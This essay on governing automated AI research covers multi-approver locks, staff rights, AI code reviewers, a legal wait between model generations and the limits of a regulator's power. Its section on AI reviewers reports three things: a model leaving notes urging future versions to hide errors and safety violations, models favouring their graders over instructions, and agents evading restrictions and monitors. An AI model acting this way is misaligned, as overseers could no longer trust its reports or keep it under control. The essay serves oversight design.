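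In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles for a federal law: testing, risk assessments, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. For automated research, this requirement matters most, because a rule that applies only at release comes too late to affect that research.

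### Approval by several people

Engineers who give new models access to the company's code might object to doing so. If agents take over that work, the company could replace this check by setting its computers to grant access only after, say, three named people have each approved it with their own cryptographic key. The company could apply the same rule to large training runs, releases, and changes to the systems that monitor agents.

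To prevent theft, some companies already require more than one person to authorise access to their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When Anthropic introduced stronger security in May 2025, it said that two people would have to authorise access. This rule is harder to use against a company's own leaders, because they usually decide who can give that authorisation.

Suppose each of three approvers has a 50% chance of blocking a reckless decision. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one blocks it is 87.5%. If all three owe their jobs to the chief executive and tend to decide alike, that chance falls toward 50%. So it would help if the chief executive, the board and the staff each appointed one. But if each approver also wrongly blocks 5% of sound decisions, the company loses or delays about 14% of them.

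Stopping a training run should be easier than starting one. A company could let a single approver halt a run immediately but require a second to keep it halted for more than two days, so that no one person could hold up the company for long.

Locks like these work only if the approvers check what they approve. An approver who gets 40 requests a day will soon stop reading them, and one who reads only an agent's summary may miss what the agent left out. Agents that control the computers might also find a way around the locks, as agents got around other restrictions in 2026.

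### What staff could ask for now

Staff could demand some of these protections while the company still needs their work. The protections would have to keep working without staff's future cooperation, because the company may drop a promise once staff can no longer pressure it. Google, for example, dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons after seven years.

One modest demand would be a contractual right for any employee to speak privately with embedded evaluators, directors and regulators without losing shares or severance pay. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can talk to, so such a right would change a great deal there while placing little burden on the company.

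Staff could also ask the company to guarantee that a minimum number of employees, for example 30, would know how it had trained each frontier model and see the unredacted test results. If each person had the same 2% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 45%. Leaks would become more likely too, and companies have good reason to fear them. Anthropic already guarantees at least 200 employees access to its full risk reports, but the guarantee is part of a policy that the company can change, as it did in July.

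Board seats would give staff some authority even after their work had lost its value. German law lets employees elect a third of the supervisory board at many companies with more than 500 workers and half at those with more than 2,000. A company that automated its research might shrink below these thresholds, so an AI company's staff would be better off with a number of seats that doesn't depend on headcount. Staff would not always use their votes for safety, as OpenAI's would have voted to keep Sam Altman when the board fired him in 2023.

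No frontier company is publicly known to have agreed to terms like these. But companies competing to hire researchers do respond to what those researchers want. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Candidates can exert this pressure without a union or a strike, but only while companies still compete for them.

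### AI reviewers and AI refusals

AI systems can read every change to a training program, which no group of people can do. Frontier companies already use them to review code and monitor agents. The main concern is that these reviewers may share the faults they are supposed to find. UA.News reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and violations of safety requirements from users. A reviewer with the same tendency would be worse than none, because people would assume there were no problems when it reported none.

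The company's leaders could also train the reviewer to overlook what they do, although training does not always produce the loyalty they want. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as training progressed, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. Training can therefore produce a reviewer that does not do what anyone intended, which makes it harder for leaders to get one that covers for them and for anyone to get one that checks reliably.

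A company could reduce both problems by using a reviewer from another developer and letting outside evaluators control it. The evaluators could also plant violations in the logs to estimate how many the reviewer misses. If it catches 45 of 50, for example, it may miss about one in ten real violations, or more if those are better hidden. METR has stress-tested one of OpenAI's monitors, and the two organizations have provisionally agreed on a broader test.

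The AI systems could also refuse to take part in wrongdoing. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately. AI workers trained this way could refuse to help with a coup, as soldiers and officials can.

Anthropic could train this instruction out of the model. The safeguard would be stronger if several people had to approve any change to this part of its training, and if evaluators could confirm that the version running inside the company was the one they had tested. A short list of things to refuse, such as falsifying a log or deceiving the board, would reduce the risk that the model also refuses legitimate orders.

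### Slowing down to buy time

All of these measures take time to build, and evaluators need time to use them. Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have done much with the extra time. In his view, testing the models of 2023 for dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believes another year or two of alignment research before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger.

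Amodei's most specific proposal is a wait between training a model and using it to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

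The effect depends on how fast the loop already runs. If work on the next model stopped completely during the wait, each round would take this much longer:

| Time to build the next model | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% longer | 75% longer |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 4 times as long |
| 7 days | 3 times as long | About 14 times as long |

In practice, researchers would continue with older models, so the delay would be smaller. But a wait still suits this danger because it sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, which rules out the runaway case in which rounds keep getting shorter. As the table shows, a 90-day wait allows at most four rounds a year, however quickly AI systems do the research, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26.

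Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that Anthropic has moved some technical staff to alignment and security and plans to move another 100. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that the company's engineers have found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, and that it kept announcing more powerful models after Amodei's first essay.

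Checking that a company has slowed down would be difficult. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that verification would be "a nightmare", and others thought that enforcement might require unjustifiable surveillance. Even the simple 14-day rule has a loophole, because work that a company classes as safety research may also make the next model more capable. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They could compare records of which model wrote which code with the dates each model became available.

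A slowdown that applied only to releases would be much easier to verify, but it could make matters worse. Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but suggested that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would then keep automating their research at full speed, using models that nobody outside could examine.

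President Trump rejected a slowdown because he regards AI as a race between countries. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei shares some of Trump's concern. He opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by American companies alone would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. One such delay seems tolerable, but a series of them would require Chinese cooperation.

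In June 2025, before this proposal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accused Amodei of believing that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Huang also argued that safe development happens in the open. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down, but Huang has a point about openness, though it supports reports and outside evaluators more than it supports going faster.

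Delay also hurts people waiting for what AI might produce. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Either kind of federal law may have a better chance in the Democratic Congress that takes over in January, but Trump could veto it.

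### Power for the regulator

An agency that can delay or block any model would hold much of the power that these measures are meant to keep from company leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, Freedom Bunker reports. He argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. To avoid this, SB 53 and RAISE apply their main duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

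Lawmakers could divide the power to oversee AI companies. In passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei asks that states remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed the rules. Courts and state governments could then act when a federal agency did not. California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI over what he describes as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested those claims, and a lawsuit can penalise a company only after the harm is done.

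The agency's powers could be narrow. It might be able to delay a model for 90 days, but have to publish its reasons and persuade a court before extending the delay. That would give officials less opportunity to favour one company or extract concessions from another, but it would also limit what they could do about a model that was still dangerous after 90 days. Limiting the agency's power to block models would not help if a government wanted a dangerous model for its own use. In that case, evaluators with the right to publish their findings and employees able to refuse to work on the model would be more useful than the agency.
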